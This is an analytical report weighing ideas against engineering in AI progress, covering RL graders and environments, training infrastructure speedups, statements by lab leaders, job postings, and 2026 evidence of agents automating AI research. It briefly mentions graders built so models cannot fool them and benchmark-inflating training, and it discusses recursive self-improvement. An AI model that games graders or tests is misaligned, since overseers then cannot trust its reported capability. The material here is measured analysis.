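A training environment consists of a task, the software in which a model attempts it, and a grader that scores the result. For a math problem, the grader may only need to compare two numbers. Code is harder to grade. DeepSeek collected 7,655 problems from two programming contest sites that don't publish their test cases. It had an older model write programs that generate tests, then discarded any test that correct solutions failed. From the rest, it kept tests that caught mistakes in known wrong solutions.

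The Olmo team used four kinds of grader. One compares mathematical expressions, another runs code against tests, a third checks whether an answer obeys instructions such as a length limit, and the fourth is a language model that judges ordinary conversation. The team also had the smaller model try every problem eight times before training, and removed from its training set those it solved more than 62.5% of the time. The model has little to learn from such problems, because most groups of attempts would be all or nearly all correct.

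Environments for AI agents take far more work. Millidge describes near-perfect copies of websites such as Airbnb and Amazon, as well as browsers, terminals and file systems, and recordings of people using them. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including environments. Millidge compares all this to the expert systems of earlier decades, but with experts supplying examples of their reasoning instead of rules.

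Slow training environments can limit a model even when the method works. DeepSeek reports that R1 was not much better than V3 at software engineering because checking each attempt took so long that the company did little reinforcement learning on such tasks. The same model and method produced sharply higher scores in math, so the case is unusually direct evidence of how much capability can depend on engineering.

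### What makes this training scale

In pre-training, a chip can process all the tokens of a text at once, but in reinforcement learning the model has to write its attempts one token at a time, and some attempts are far longer than others. When the Olmo team trained its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, the chips that update the model spent 75% of their time waiting for attempts. The team used about five times as much compute for writing attempts as for learning from them.

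Ettinger and colleagues measured how three changes to the software increased speed:

| Version | Tokens per second | Speedup from this change |
|---|---|---|
| Software from Olmo 2 | 881 | – |
| Start a new attempt as soon as another ends | 975 | 1.11× |
| Let chips update without waiting for each other | 1,358 | 1.39× |
| Update the model while it is still writing | 2,949 | 2.17× |

Together, the changes made generation 3.3 times as fast. The last change is partly an idea, since different versions of the model may write different parts of one answer. The team took it from an earlier paper. A full training run for the 7-billion-parameter model took about 15 days with an early version of the software and 6 days with a newer one, with similar results.

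Utilization rose only from 0.30% to 1.01%, compared with 41–43% in Olmo 3's pre-training. This kind of work is usually limited by how fast the chip can read its memory, and the final version already reached 43% of that speed. By this measure, better software could make the same kind of generation at most 2.3 times as fast, so the low utilization doesn't mean that another hundredfold speedup is possible.

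The speedup allowed much longer training. After the first release, the Olmo team continued its best run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, going from 750 steps to 2,300. The model's score on the 2025 AIME rose from 72.5 to 78.1, and a score for following precise instructions rose from 47.6 to 68.1. Performance was still improving when the team ran out of compute. If the 3.3× speedup held for this run, the old software would have needed about 70 days for the extra training.

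Better algorithms matter as well. Epoch AI cites a 2025 study by Khatri and colleagues in which changes to the reinforcement learning algorithm altered the slope of the training curve, so their value depends on scale. Olmo 3 uses GRPO with several published changes, such as skipping groups in which every attempt gets the same reward. Another change corrects a problem that the software itself creates. One program writes the attempts and another does the training, and they give slightly different probabilities for the same token even with identical parameters. The team multiplies the loss for each token by

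min(p_train / p_write, ρ)

where p_train and p_write are the two probabilities and ρ is a cap. Anyone can write this formula down and reuse it, but it would be unnecessary if the two programs agreed exactly.

### Whether reasoning models were an idea

The best reason to call this advance an idea is that DeepSeek started with a model it already had, so neither a new architecture nor a larger pre-training run can explain the rise from 15.6% to 77.9%. The central rule was simply to reward correct answers and leave the reasoning free, and other teams soon built on it. Epoch AI lists an estimate that early reasoning models gave roughly a tenfold gain in compute efficiency on hard science and math questions. Better graders and faster software would have achieved little if DeepSeek had used them only to train the model to imitate human solutions.

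The best reason to call DeepSeek's work engineering is that nearly all the parts already existed. Reinforcement learning of this type was more than 30 years old, and well-tuned PPO performed nearly as well as GRPO. DeepSeek needed a strong base model, tens of thousands of suitable problems, graders that a model couldn't easily fool, and a system that could produce millions of long attempts.

DeepSeek's main experiment doesn't separate the effect of the idea from that of the engineering, because it compares the model before and after the whole reinforcement learning stage. The idea best explains why reasoning improved so suddenly, while engineering has had more influence on which tasks improved and by how much. Once reasoning models existed, their output also became training data. The larger Olmo 3 model scored 66.2 on the 2025 AIME after learning mainly from other models' written reasoning,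 before any reinforcement learning of its own.

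## What practitioners say and whom the labs hire

DeepSeek published a list of who did what on R1. Most companies don't publish such lists, so outsiders rely on what model builders say about their work and on whom the companies try to hire. Both kinds of evidence are biased. Nearly all the best-known statements come from people who were recruiting, raising money or running a competing company at the time.

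### Engineers' accounts

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and president, wrote in *It's time to become an ML engineer* (2022) that great engineers can contribute as much to future progress as great researchers. He argued that new abilities come from using more compute than anyone has used before, and that this takes deep software skill. Engineers have to coordinate the computers, write the frameworks, and enable a small team to run a massive system.

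Brockman added that only about half the software engineers he had seen enter the field succeeded. Those who did were happy to be wrong, which helped because many intuitions from other kinds of software don't apply. Even by his account, research engineering is a different skill from ordinary programming. But the post gives no example of a model that improved because of better engineering. It ends with his email address and an invitation to apply for a job.

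His emphasis may have changed since. In April 2026 he spoke at an event run by Sequoia Capital, which published the conversation as *Why Human Attention Is the New Bottleneck* (2026). If the title reflects his view, he no longer considers software skill the scarcest input.

Yi Tay, a researcher who left Google to co-found the startup Reka, gave a more useful account because he described particular failures. In *Training great LLMs entirely from ground up in the wilderness as a startup* (2024), Tay wrote that Reka rented several clusters, each with hundreds to thousands of chips. Clusters with the same type of GPU ranged from passable to unusable. Some had machines that failed every few hours because of bad cables or faulty GPUs. Others had such slow storage that saving a copy of the model could time out, and utilization fell sharply whenever a colleague moved a large data set. Reka wrote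 its own tools for monitoring and saving, and installed its own file system. Tay says this raised utilization by a "nontrivial" amount but gives no figures.

Tay once accidentally left a 20-billion-parameter model training for a month at Google, and the job never failed. Tay isn't sure whether Google's chips were that reliable or whether a dedicated hardware team fixed problems before researchers heard of them. This is a good reason to be careful with testimony from large laboratories, because a researcher there can honestly credit a result to ideas without noticing how much other people's engineering contributed.

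Tay also gives a lot of credit to judgment. A large company might test a change at 1, 8, 64 and 300 billion parameters and keep only what works at each size. Reka couldn't afford this, so it changed many things at once and relied on instinct, with only a few short trial runs before its 7- and 21-billion-parameter models. Most of this work counts as tuning, because it involved choosing settings for known methods, but the team had learned to do it over years at other laboratories.

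The post partly advertises Reka, which Tay says matched GPT-3.5 in less than a year. Still, its emphasis on infrastructure is unexpected, because Tay wrote in *Returning to Google DeepMind* of identifying more as a scientist or researcher than anything else. Tay now uses the description "scientist & engineer" on a personal website.

Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes how the company trained SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, on 11 trillion tokens. Hugging Face says that successful teams consistently stand out for how quickly they finish one model and start the next. It calls data curation by far the most influential part of the work itself, and warns against the natural tendency to work on architecture instead. It advises starting from a proven design, as Kimi K2's developers did with DeepSeek-V3, and adopting a change only after a test shows that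 it helps.

Some of the testing is needed because reasoning is a poor guide. Scientific papers, for example, look like ideal training text but can make small models worse. Testing also helps because things break, as when Hugging Face restarted one training run after a trillion tokens. Lewis Tunstall, who co-wrote the playbook, says in the summary of a lecture, *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs*, that most of the decisions that really mattered never make it into the final paper.

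Hugging Face publishes popular training data, so it has some interest in saying that data matters most, though Patel and Han's small-scale experiment supports the claim. A bigger limitation is that the advice is for teams using known methods. Such a team can take the Transformer and mixture-of-experts layers from other people's papers. The remaining work is mostly engineering, so engineering explains why one team does better than another.

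### Sutskever and the age of research

Ilya Sutskever made the best-known case for ideas to Dwarkesh Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025). Sutskever co-authored AlexNet and GPT-3, was OpenAI's chief scientist, and now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which he co-founded.

Sutskever calls 2012–2020 an age of research, when people tried many things to see what worked, and 2020–2025 an age of scaling. Once it was clear that more data and compute reliably gave better models, companies preferred to spend on those because it was a much safer investment than asking researchers to come up with new ideas. Everyone did the same thing, until there were "more companies than ideas". But the supply of text is finite, and compute is already so large that Sutskever doubts another hundredfold increase would transform the models. He therefore expects a return to research,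 this time with big computers.

He is most concerned that models generalize much worse than people. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours. Models do very well on hard tests, he says, but have had much less economic effect than their scores suggest. One of his explanations is that companies have whole teams that build reinforcement learning environments and take inspiration from the public tests. He compares the resulting models to a student who practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours and will probably have a worse career than a classmate who did well after 100 hours.

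If he is right, some of the gain from data engineering is in test scores more than in capability. Millidge made a similar point about training data that resembles the tests. Benchmark studies would then overstate what data engineering has contributed.

Sutskever says the two main bottlenecks in research are having ideas and having the compute and engineering to carry them out. He says people in the 1990s had good ideas but could give only tiny demonstrations, which convinced nobody. He thinks there is now enough compute that ideas are scarcer.

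Sutskever also separates ideas that save compute from more fundamental ones. A value function, for instance, estimates partway through a task how well the attempt is going, so the model can learn before the final result. He expects value functions to make reinforcement learning more efficient, but thinks a model could learn the same things more slowly without one, which makes them an ordinary compute-equivalent gain. But he believes better generalization depends on some principle that current methods lack. He has opinions about what it is but wouldn't discuss them, because companies no longer share such ideas freely.

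Sutskever's description of research taste shows how closely ideas depend on correct code. When an experiment fails, the idea may be wrong or the program may have a bug, and a researcher often can't tell which from the result alone. He decides whether to keep debugging based on a strong belief about how things ought to work. But the same belief can keep a team working on a bad idea for a long time.

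Soon after the interview, he softened one part of it, clarifying that scaling current methods will keep bringing improvements and won't stall, but that "something important" will still be missing (The Decoder, 2025).

A few people at other new companies, including Sutton's Oak Lab, also want to change the basic methods. Aakanksha Chowdhery of Reflection AI argued in The TWIML AI Podcast's *Rethinking Pre-Training for Agentic AI with Aakanksha Chowdhery* (2025) that agents need different training objectives, attention mechanisms and data from the start, because post-training can't supply everything. The objectives and attention mechanisms are ideas by the definition used here, and the data is engineering.

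Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's head of research, takes the opposite view in Sequoia Capital's interview *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do whatever a human mind can.) One of his examples is robotics, where companies that build on existing language and vision models can now solve problems such as folding laundry in months instead of years. McGrew's opinion is interesting because a former head of research might be expected to stress the research still to be done. But his view, like Sutskever's, is a forecast, and neither man offers a measurement to support it.

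### How much compute it takes to test an idea

Sutskever's argument depends on whether a fairly small company can find out which of its ideas are good. He says that proving an idea takes far less compute than building the best possible product. AlexNet needed two GPUs, he points out, and no experiment in the original Transformer paper used more than 64, which he reckons equal about two current GPUs.

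Patel objected that the Transformer became the standard only after people had tested it with more and more compute. He asked how SSI, if it had 50 ideas, would know which was the next Transformer. Sutskever replied that SSI had raised $3 billion, and that larger companies devote much of their compute to serving customers and much of their research effort to product features. Patel then cited public estimates that OpenAI spends $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone. Sutskever answered that a big company splits this among many projects.

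Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, disagrees with him about testing. On 20VC's *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis on Why AGI is Bigger than the Industrial Revolution* (April 2026), he called compute the biggest bottleneck, according to a transcript by Versolexis. He said this was partly because researchers have to test a new algorithm at a reasonable scale, since one that hasn't been tested that way may not work in the main system.

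For most ideas, the experiments support Hassabis. Narang and colleagues, and later Zhao and colleagues, found that most published changes to the Transformer did little in a new setting, and optimizer gains shrank as models grew. Very large improvements are easier to see. In Gundlach's tests, the Transformer already had a large advantage over the LSTM in tiny models. SSI's plan makes sense if its ideas are that good, but outsiders can't judge them because the company keeps them secret. Sutskever also had an incentive to tell investors that $3 billion was enough to test them.

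### Hassabis on scaling and innovation

At the end of 2025, Hassabis said on Google DeepMind's podcast that about half of the company's effort goes into scaling and half into innovation, and that he would bet that reaching AGI will take both. The figure is hard to use as evidence because he didn't say whether he meant people, money or chips. Scaling and innovation also don't correspond to engineering and ideas, since scaling includes buying hardware, and a new method needs plenty of engineering before anyone can test it.

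In that interview he said he likes it when progress gets harder, because a company then needs world-class science as well as world-class engineering, and he called such science Google DeepMind's specialty. By April 2026 he put this more strongly, saying that it was getting harder to extract gains from existing ideas, so labs that can invent new algorithms would have a growing advantage over the next few years. He also said that Google and DeepMind had made about 90% of the breakthroughs behind the modern AI industry. He is therefore predicting a growing need for the kind of work he considers his own company's strength.

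When the 20VC host, Harry Stebbings, asked why Google DeepMind had caught up with its rivals, Hassabis mentioned the strength of its researchers but attributed much of the change to organization. Google had brought its researchers together and pooled its compute so that it could build one very large model instead of two or three competing ones. He described this as assembling ingredients the company already had. His answer is better evidence than the 50–50 split because it concerns past events and doesn't flatter the company's inventors.

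Hassabis also said that open-source developers usually need about six months to work out and reimplement the leading labs' ideas. If so, a new idea gives its inventor only a short lead, and to stay ahead, a company needs either a steady supply of ideas or better execution.

### Amodei's compute multipliers

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls the improvements that laboratories find "compute multipliers". With a multiplier of 2, a company can spend $5 million to train a model that would have cost $10 million. Amodei says every frontier company regularly finds many of these, often small (about 1.2×), sometimes medium (about 2×) and occasionally very large (about 10×). He guesses that the total is about 4× a year.

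If the multipliers are independent, one medium and four small ones give 2 × 1.2⁴, or about 4.1×, and 12 or 13 small ones would equal a single very large one. Amodei doesn't say how often each size occurs, so we can't tell from his account whether most of the progress comes from many small improvements or a few big ones. Assuming independence also probably overstates the combined gain, since changes made together in Gundlach's ablations gained less than the product of their separate gains.

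Amodei calls all of these improvements ideas, whether they change the architecture or run a model more efficiently on the hardware. The second kind is engineering by this report's definition, and his opinion of DeepSeek shows that he rates it highly. He considers V3, the base model, the real innovation, and says its advances were mostly in engineering efficiency. R1 attracted far more public attention, but he found it much less interesting because it essentially replicated OpenAI's o1, which several companies with a strong base model could have done.

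He treats the arrival of reinforcement learning for reasoning separately, as a change in what companies are scaling, so the 4× figure leaves out what may be the most important new idea of the period.

Byrnes thinks the figure of 4× a year is probably too high because it counts some gains twice. Over seven years, that rate would compound to about 16,000×, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that even a cautious reading of Amodei implies at least 3,000×. Byrnes attributes less than 10× since 2018 to better learning algorithms, excluding the well-tuned Transformer itself.

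The suspected double counting comes from engineering. One example is the company whose utilization drops when it buys more chips and then recovers. In another, a company buys chips that can do faster arithmetic with fewer bits, and its engineers then get the model to train well that way, which cuts the cost by a factor of 1.3. Amodei might count this as a compute multiplier of 1.3, but an outsider would already have counted it as better hardware, so multiplying the two figures would count the gain twice.

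This is a mistake if the 4× is multiplied by growth in FLOP, as in the usual calculation of effective compute. Amodei measures cost in dollars and says that new hardware has the same effect as a better method. A cost multiplier can include better chips if it is multiplied by growth in spending.

Hardware can't explain the whole gap. Byrnes cites an Epoch AI figure that operations per dollar rise by 30% a year. Dividing Amodei's 4× a year by 1.3 leaves about 3.1× a year for everything else. Better data may account for much of that, and Byrnes accepts that Amodei may be counting it in his figure.

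Some commenters suggested that Amodei meant 4× only as the current rate. Byrnes rejects this reading, but Amodei's wording gives it some support. He cites a 2020 estimate from his team of 1.68× a year, which left out hardware and efficiency, and says progress has probably sped up a lot since then. If the yearly rate had risen steadily from 1.68× to 4×, the total over five years would be about 120×, compared with roughly 1,000× at a constant 4×. The lower total is easier to reconcile with Byrnes's breakdown of nanochat, where costs fell 600-fold in seven years with hardware included.

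Amodei had a reason to prefer a high estimate. He argues in his essay that DeepSeek's low costs were no reason to relax American export controls on chips, because they were roughly on trend. If costs fall 4× a year, and DeepSeek's model was about 2× behind on the scaling curve, as he judged, an eightfold saving would be normal. At 2.5× a year, the expected saving would be only fivefold, and DeepSeek would look more exceptional. But Amodei has seen confidential results from many training runs, while Byrnes acknowledges having none. The 4× is probably an informed guess about cost that combines the effects of ideas, engineering and some hardware.

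### Job postings

Companies reveal some of their priorities when they hire. In March 2026, Denain and Hutcheson sorted the open roles at leading American laboratories for Epoch AI in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* Research roles were a small share of the total at the two companies they break down.

| Share of open roles | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
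| Research | 12% | 7% |
| Sales and related work | 31% | 28% |
| Sales and related work a year earlier | 17% | 18% |
| Helping customers adopt AI (part of sales) | 11% | 17% |

Job postings show where a company wants more people now, which depends on whom it already has. A company with enough researchers and a fast-growing business will advertise for salespeople. Research's 7% or 12% share of postings therefore doesn't measure its contribution to progress. Denain and Hutcheson also warn that one posting may lead to one hire, ten hires or none, and that a team with 20 openings may be large or may not exist yet.

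The number of people a task needs is also a poor measure of its importance. Hugging Face estimates that two or three people with enough compute could now pre-train a model like Llama 3. A company that depends completely on pre-training might therefore advertise very few jobs in it.

The job descriptions are more informative than the totals. OpenAI had 21 openings for work on designing its own chips, about 3% of its listings and nearly half as many as it had for research. Anthropic had none, but was hiring people to oversee the design and construction of data centers. It was also hiring for an Environment Scaling team, which builds reinforcement learning environments and manages outside suppliers, and for another team that builds very realistic settings for long tasks. This fits Sutskever's remark that companies have teams for this work. xAI had 27 openings for producing human data, work that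 other labs mostly outsource or advertise less openly.

Wu, Denain and Ho (2026), in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, did a similar study of six Chinese companies in June. They didn't divide the jobs into research and engineering, but several postings show the kinds of engineering the companies need. ByteDance wanted an expert to speed up its language models on Nvidia GPUs. It also wanted someone to optimize AI workloads on different kinds of chip, preferably someone who knew Chinese chips such as Huawei's Ascend. As the FlashAttention kernels showed, fast code for one chip may run badly or not at all on another, so a company that has to use several kinds of chip needs more of this work. DeepSeek and MiniMax advertised jobs in running or building data centers. At Z.ai, a new unit called X-Lab was hiring to explore new research directions, including model architectures.

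The Chinese companies asked for much less experience, an average minimum of 1.6 years compared with 5.5 at the American laboratories. Part of the gap comes from counting campus recruitment as zero years; among postings that state a figure, the averages were 3.4 and 5.5. The Chinese government urges universities to treat campus recruitment as graduates' main route into work, which may explain some of the difference. The difference might also suggest that new graduates can quickly learn frontier engineering, but the postings don't show how much experience the team leaders have.

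### Job titles and working hours

Job titles don't separate research from engineering very well either. *The AI Roles Continuum* (Piskala, 2026) collects job descriptions and company statements from several large AI employers. Anthropic gives all its technical staff the title "Member of Technical Staff". It says that its engineers do a lot of research and its researchers do a lot of engineering. It also says that engineers are authors on all its papers, and often the first author. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have separate research engineers, but both expect them to know machine learning well, and DeepMind also expects them to help develop new algorithms.

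At Meta, the title "research scientist" can be misleading. One new research scientist with a PhD described an interview much like a standard software engineering interview and a job that mainly involved writing backend software and tools. Someone counting research scientists there would count that work as research.

Shared job titles show that the labs want people who can handle both research and engineering, which suggests that both skills matter. They don't prove Piskala's conclusion that the boundary between the two jobs has largely collapsed, because people with the same title may do different work. Job descriptions are also weak evidence for that conclusion. They are recruiting material, and a company that wants excellent programmers has good reason to tell them they will do research.

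A full record of working hours would be better evidence than job titles, but it still wouldn't measure contribution. Engineering may well take up most of the labor in AI experiments while progress depends heavily on a few people who choose which approaches get a large run. If they choose badly, the company wastes a lot of excellent engineering. Faster engineering delivers results sooner and makes each experiment cheaper, so they can test more options before they commit, but they still have to judge which untested option to pick.

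Piskala also quotes a research engineer on a problem that either kind of work could solve. Training on many chips slows down when the chips spend too long combining their gradients. An engineer can write a faster program for combining them, or the team can change the training method so that it updates the parameters less often, and correct mathematically for the resulting mismatch. A team that does one has less need of the other. The research engineer thought the ability to weigh these options against each other is what makes someone in the job valuable.

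## What happened when AI took over much of the engineering

During 2026, AI agents took over much of the coding at the leading laboratories. An agent is a language model that works on a task for minutes or hours, writing and running code. Agents make engineering labor far cheaper, so their use gives a rough test of how much engineering limits progress. Progress should speed up much more if the main limit is a shortage of engineering labor than if it is a shortage of good ideas.

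The test measures only the effect of adding more engineering. A laboratory that already had all the engineering it could use would gain nothing from more, even if its models would be far worse without the engineering it has.

### Amdahl's law

Coding is only part of research, so research speeds up by less than coding does. Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the size of the effect, just as it does for a faster attention kernel in a whole model. If a share s of the work becomes k times as fast, the whole becomes

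1 / (1 − s + s/k)

times as fast. If coding is half the work and becomes 10 times as fast, research becomes 1 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8, times as fast. Even if coding took no time at all, the other half of the work would remain, so research could never go more than twice as fast. If engineering as a whole is 80% of the work, the same tenfold speedup makes research 3.6 times as fast, and the limit is fivefold.

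AlphaEvolve, a 2025 Google DeepMind system that uses language models to write and improve programs, is a small, measured example of AI doing this engineering. It made a matrix-multiplication kernel used in training Gemini, Google's main model, 23% faster. This cut Gemini's total training time by 1%, which implies that the kernel accounted for only about 5% of it. AlphaEvolve saved a much larger share of the engineering labor, reducing the work of optimizing the kernel from months to days.

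Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, which hasn't been true at Anthropic. The company reported that its contributors each merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, points out that if coding was half the job and each project still needed the same amount of code, code output could at most double, because the other half of the work would take as long as before (Kwa, 2026). An eightfold rise would then mean that each project uses at least four times as much code as before, unless AI has also sped up the other half.

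The extra code may be worth something, so Kwa used a more flexible formula from economics:

research output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1 − β)

where β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. With β = 0.5 and eight times the code, a researcher's output rises by √8, or about 2.8 times. More elaborate versions of the model give between 2.3 and 2.9. But AI-written code may be longer than human code that does the same thing. If it is 1.83 times as long, a rough figure from an earlier METR experiment, the gain falls to about 1.8–2.1. Researchers may also be writing code that is barely worth having. Kwa mentions colleagues who redid a project's entire statistical method for a single check.

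Kwa's best guess was 2.5, and he notes that others at METR disagree. Even if he is right, the lab as a whole speeds up by less, because researchers also need chips to run experiments. Kwa quotes a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute fixed, 2.5 times the labor gives about 1.7 times the progress.

### Inside OpenAI

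OpenAI reported in September 2026 that, by mid-August, its research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, the agents had run for less time in total than the people worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at public prices, and the top tenth more than $7,000.

The 3.1 figure measures agents' running time, not how much research they get done. It means 24.8 agent-hours for every eight hours of human work, including the time of any helpers an agent starts, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. Many agents can run at once, and an hour spent on a wrong approach counts as much as an hour spent fixing a bug.

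Two other changes are closer to the evidence the test requires. In August, the number of experiments per researcher, counting only those who ran any, reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025. Requests for help with OpenAI's research infrastructure fell. Several teams that held office hours for these problems saw fewer visitors, and one stopped holding them. The drop in requests is fairly good evidence that agents removed an engineering bottleneck, since people seem to have stopped asking because they no longer needed help. OpenAI knows of no other human-staffed channel that took over the questions.

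The increase in the number of experiments is harder to interpret. OpenAI acknowledges that its available compute also grew a lot over the period, and a researcher with more chips can run more experiments with or without agents. An experiment that takes little effort to set up may also be less worth running. The figures don't include an estimate of how much faster the models improved.

OpenAI also sorted the agents' output using Epoch AI's task list. Research and infrastructure code was the largest category in January and kept growing, while technical help and monitoring runs increased notably. High-level planning remained a very small share. Agents still needed a lot of steering. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

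A follow-up in November suggests that some engineering is still hard to delegate. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents did well at checking training runs and completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. Kernels and communication between chips matter most in inference systems. AI can therefore make routine coding easier without making research engineering equally easy, and the test has been only partly run.

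### Google DeepMind's two answers

In October 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concluded that AI was automating some parts of the company's AI research and development, but that the whole process, from an idea to a better model, had not sped up significantly. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google DeepMind's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company credited to more compute and organizational investment.

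By then AI wrote over 75% of the laboratory's production code. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that the share of code changes with roughly 75% AI involvement rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September. People still had to guide or contribute to about 88% of the changes.

This is weaker evidence than it looks that coding was never the main limit, because much of the work behind Argon probably dates from before agents were doing so much of the engineering. Google released the model on October 13, and only half a year earlier, fewer than half of code changes had involved that much AI.

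Keeping up a steady rate of progress can also take more labor each year, if the easy improvements are made first. Some of the AI labor at Google DeepMind may have prevented a slowdown. A steadily rising index can't show whether it did, because nobody knows how the index would have moved without the agents.

The laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression in an interview that the *Financial Times* published on November 29. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains and faster releases. Google had released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the AI's help includes designing architectures, tuning settings, generating training data and debugging, but notes that Kavukcuoglu didn't claim the process runs on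 its own.

The two statements don't quite contradict each other, because AI can be a major factor in progress without making it faster than before, and a company can release models more often without improving them faster. The October finding is better evidence here because it directly addresses the overall rate. Kavukcuoglu gave no figure, and an executive whose company plans to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in a year has reasons to make its progress sound impressive. But he spoke more than a month later, when the agents were improving quickly.

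Most of the work on his list is engineering by the definitions used here. Designing architectures is the exception, and the interview doesn't show how much of the gain came from it.

### Anthropic's faster year

METR reached the opposite conclusion about Anthropic in November 2026. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the speedup. Lorica reports that METR's staff spent 11 weeks on the study and interviewed roughly 15 employees.

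The estimate comes mainly from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Its slope since October 2025 was about 1.9 times the earlier slope. Depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, the result ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Including other companies' models lowered the result to 1.4. Mowshowitz (2026) acknowledges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone also fit a single jump with the release of Claude Mythos, followed by progress at the old rate, but he thinks the unreleased models rule that out.

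Anthropic's own earlier estimates were lower. In April 2026 the company said the effect of AI was "well short" of a sustained doubling. Mowshowitz cites a later estimate of at least 1.5×, published with Claude Opus 5.5 about six weeks before his post. The rise is consistent with agents contributing more, though the estimates may have used different methods.

If AI really has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, goes through the steps:

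- If training compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve about 2–3 times as fast for overall progress to double.
- Finding better methods takes both labor and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress in methods grows with the square root of labor, so labor has to increase by about 4–9 times.
- Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner. Several months later, the increase may have to be around 10 times to keep up the pace.

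Cotra, who works at METR but not on this study, calls the last figure very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally report being about 12 times as productive, which is consistent with that figure. But people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. In an earlier METR experiment, software developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

Kwa's July figure of 2.5 is far below 10. By Cotra's square-root rule, 2.5 times the labor would make methods improve about 1.6 times as fast, which isn't enough to double overall progress. Either the agents became much more useful between July and October or something besides AI labor caused part of the acceleration.

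More compute for experiments may also explain part of the acceleration. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers get faster has a strong incentive to buy them more chips, since their extra ideas are worth little until someone tests them. This is why his estimate of AI's share of the acceleration fell below half, compared with METR's 80%. The effects of the chips and the agents are hard to separate, because on this account the agents made the chips worth buying.

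Another possible explanation for the speedup is a change in training method. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), points out that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Coding agents weren't good enough then to explain the change. Anthropic's rate didn't change in 2024 but roughly doubled in late 2025. If coding agents had caused a second doubling on top of the first, nostalgebraist argues, the industry's best models should now be improving at four times the original rate, and they aren't. Each company sped up once, and Anthropic may have reached large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI did.

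Epoch AI found something similar across the industry. Three of its four measures of capability had accelerated, apparently because of reasoning models. All three concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers.

On this reading, the acceleration would be a case of one powerful method spreading from one company to another, along with the graders, environments and software it needs, and so would be weak evidence about the effects of making coding easier. METR thinks other factors probably mattered more than AI in late 2025, and credits AI mainly with the acceleration that continued afterward. Its reasons are in the redacted evidence, so outsiders can't check them. The public evidence makes nostalgebraist's explanation plausible for the start of the acceleration but doesn't settle why it continued.

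### What the agents do well

Controlled tests of AI on research tasks avoid some of these problems, because everyone does the same work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that AI models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimization tasks. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models succeed half the time at work that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours.

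A smaller METR experiment, described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), studied people working with AI. Participants in this pilot had eight hours of active work to make a fine-tuning script run faster. METR randomly gave them one of two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level the others reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8. Since everyone had AI, this is the gain from a better model, not the gain over working without AI. The task was also pure engineering, and its result was easy to measure by timing the script.

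The models did much worse when METR tested judgment. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its employees considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither task is quite the same as choosing which research idea deserves a large training run, but designing evaluations comes close because it requires seeing what is worth measuring.

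Reinforcement learning on checkable answers probably explains much of this difference. It may take months to find out whether a research direction was a good choice, while faster code is easy to check. Agents have contributed to public speed records for the same reason, though in April METR (2026) described those contributions as relatively shallow.

### Why the gain isn't larger or clearer

Progress at the laboratories has not sped up nearly as much as code output. At Anthropic, progress is about two times faster, while code output is about eight times higher. At Google DeepMind, the October report found no significant speedup in progress. Several explanations could be true at once, and they have different implications for the value of ideas and engineering.

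The measures may be poor, an explanation that favors neither ideas nor engineering. METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes from one company's data, so the choice of benchmarks alone can determine whether progress appears to accelerate. Indexes like these also lean toward tasks with clear answers, where progress may be faster than elsewhere. Google DeepMind uses its own index, so its steady trend and Anthropic's steeper one may not be comparable.

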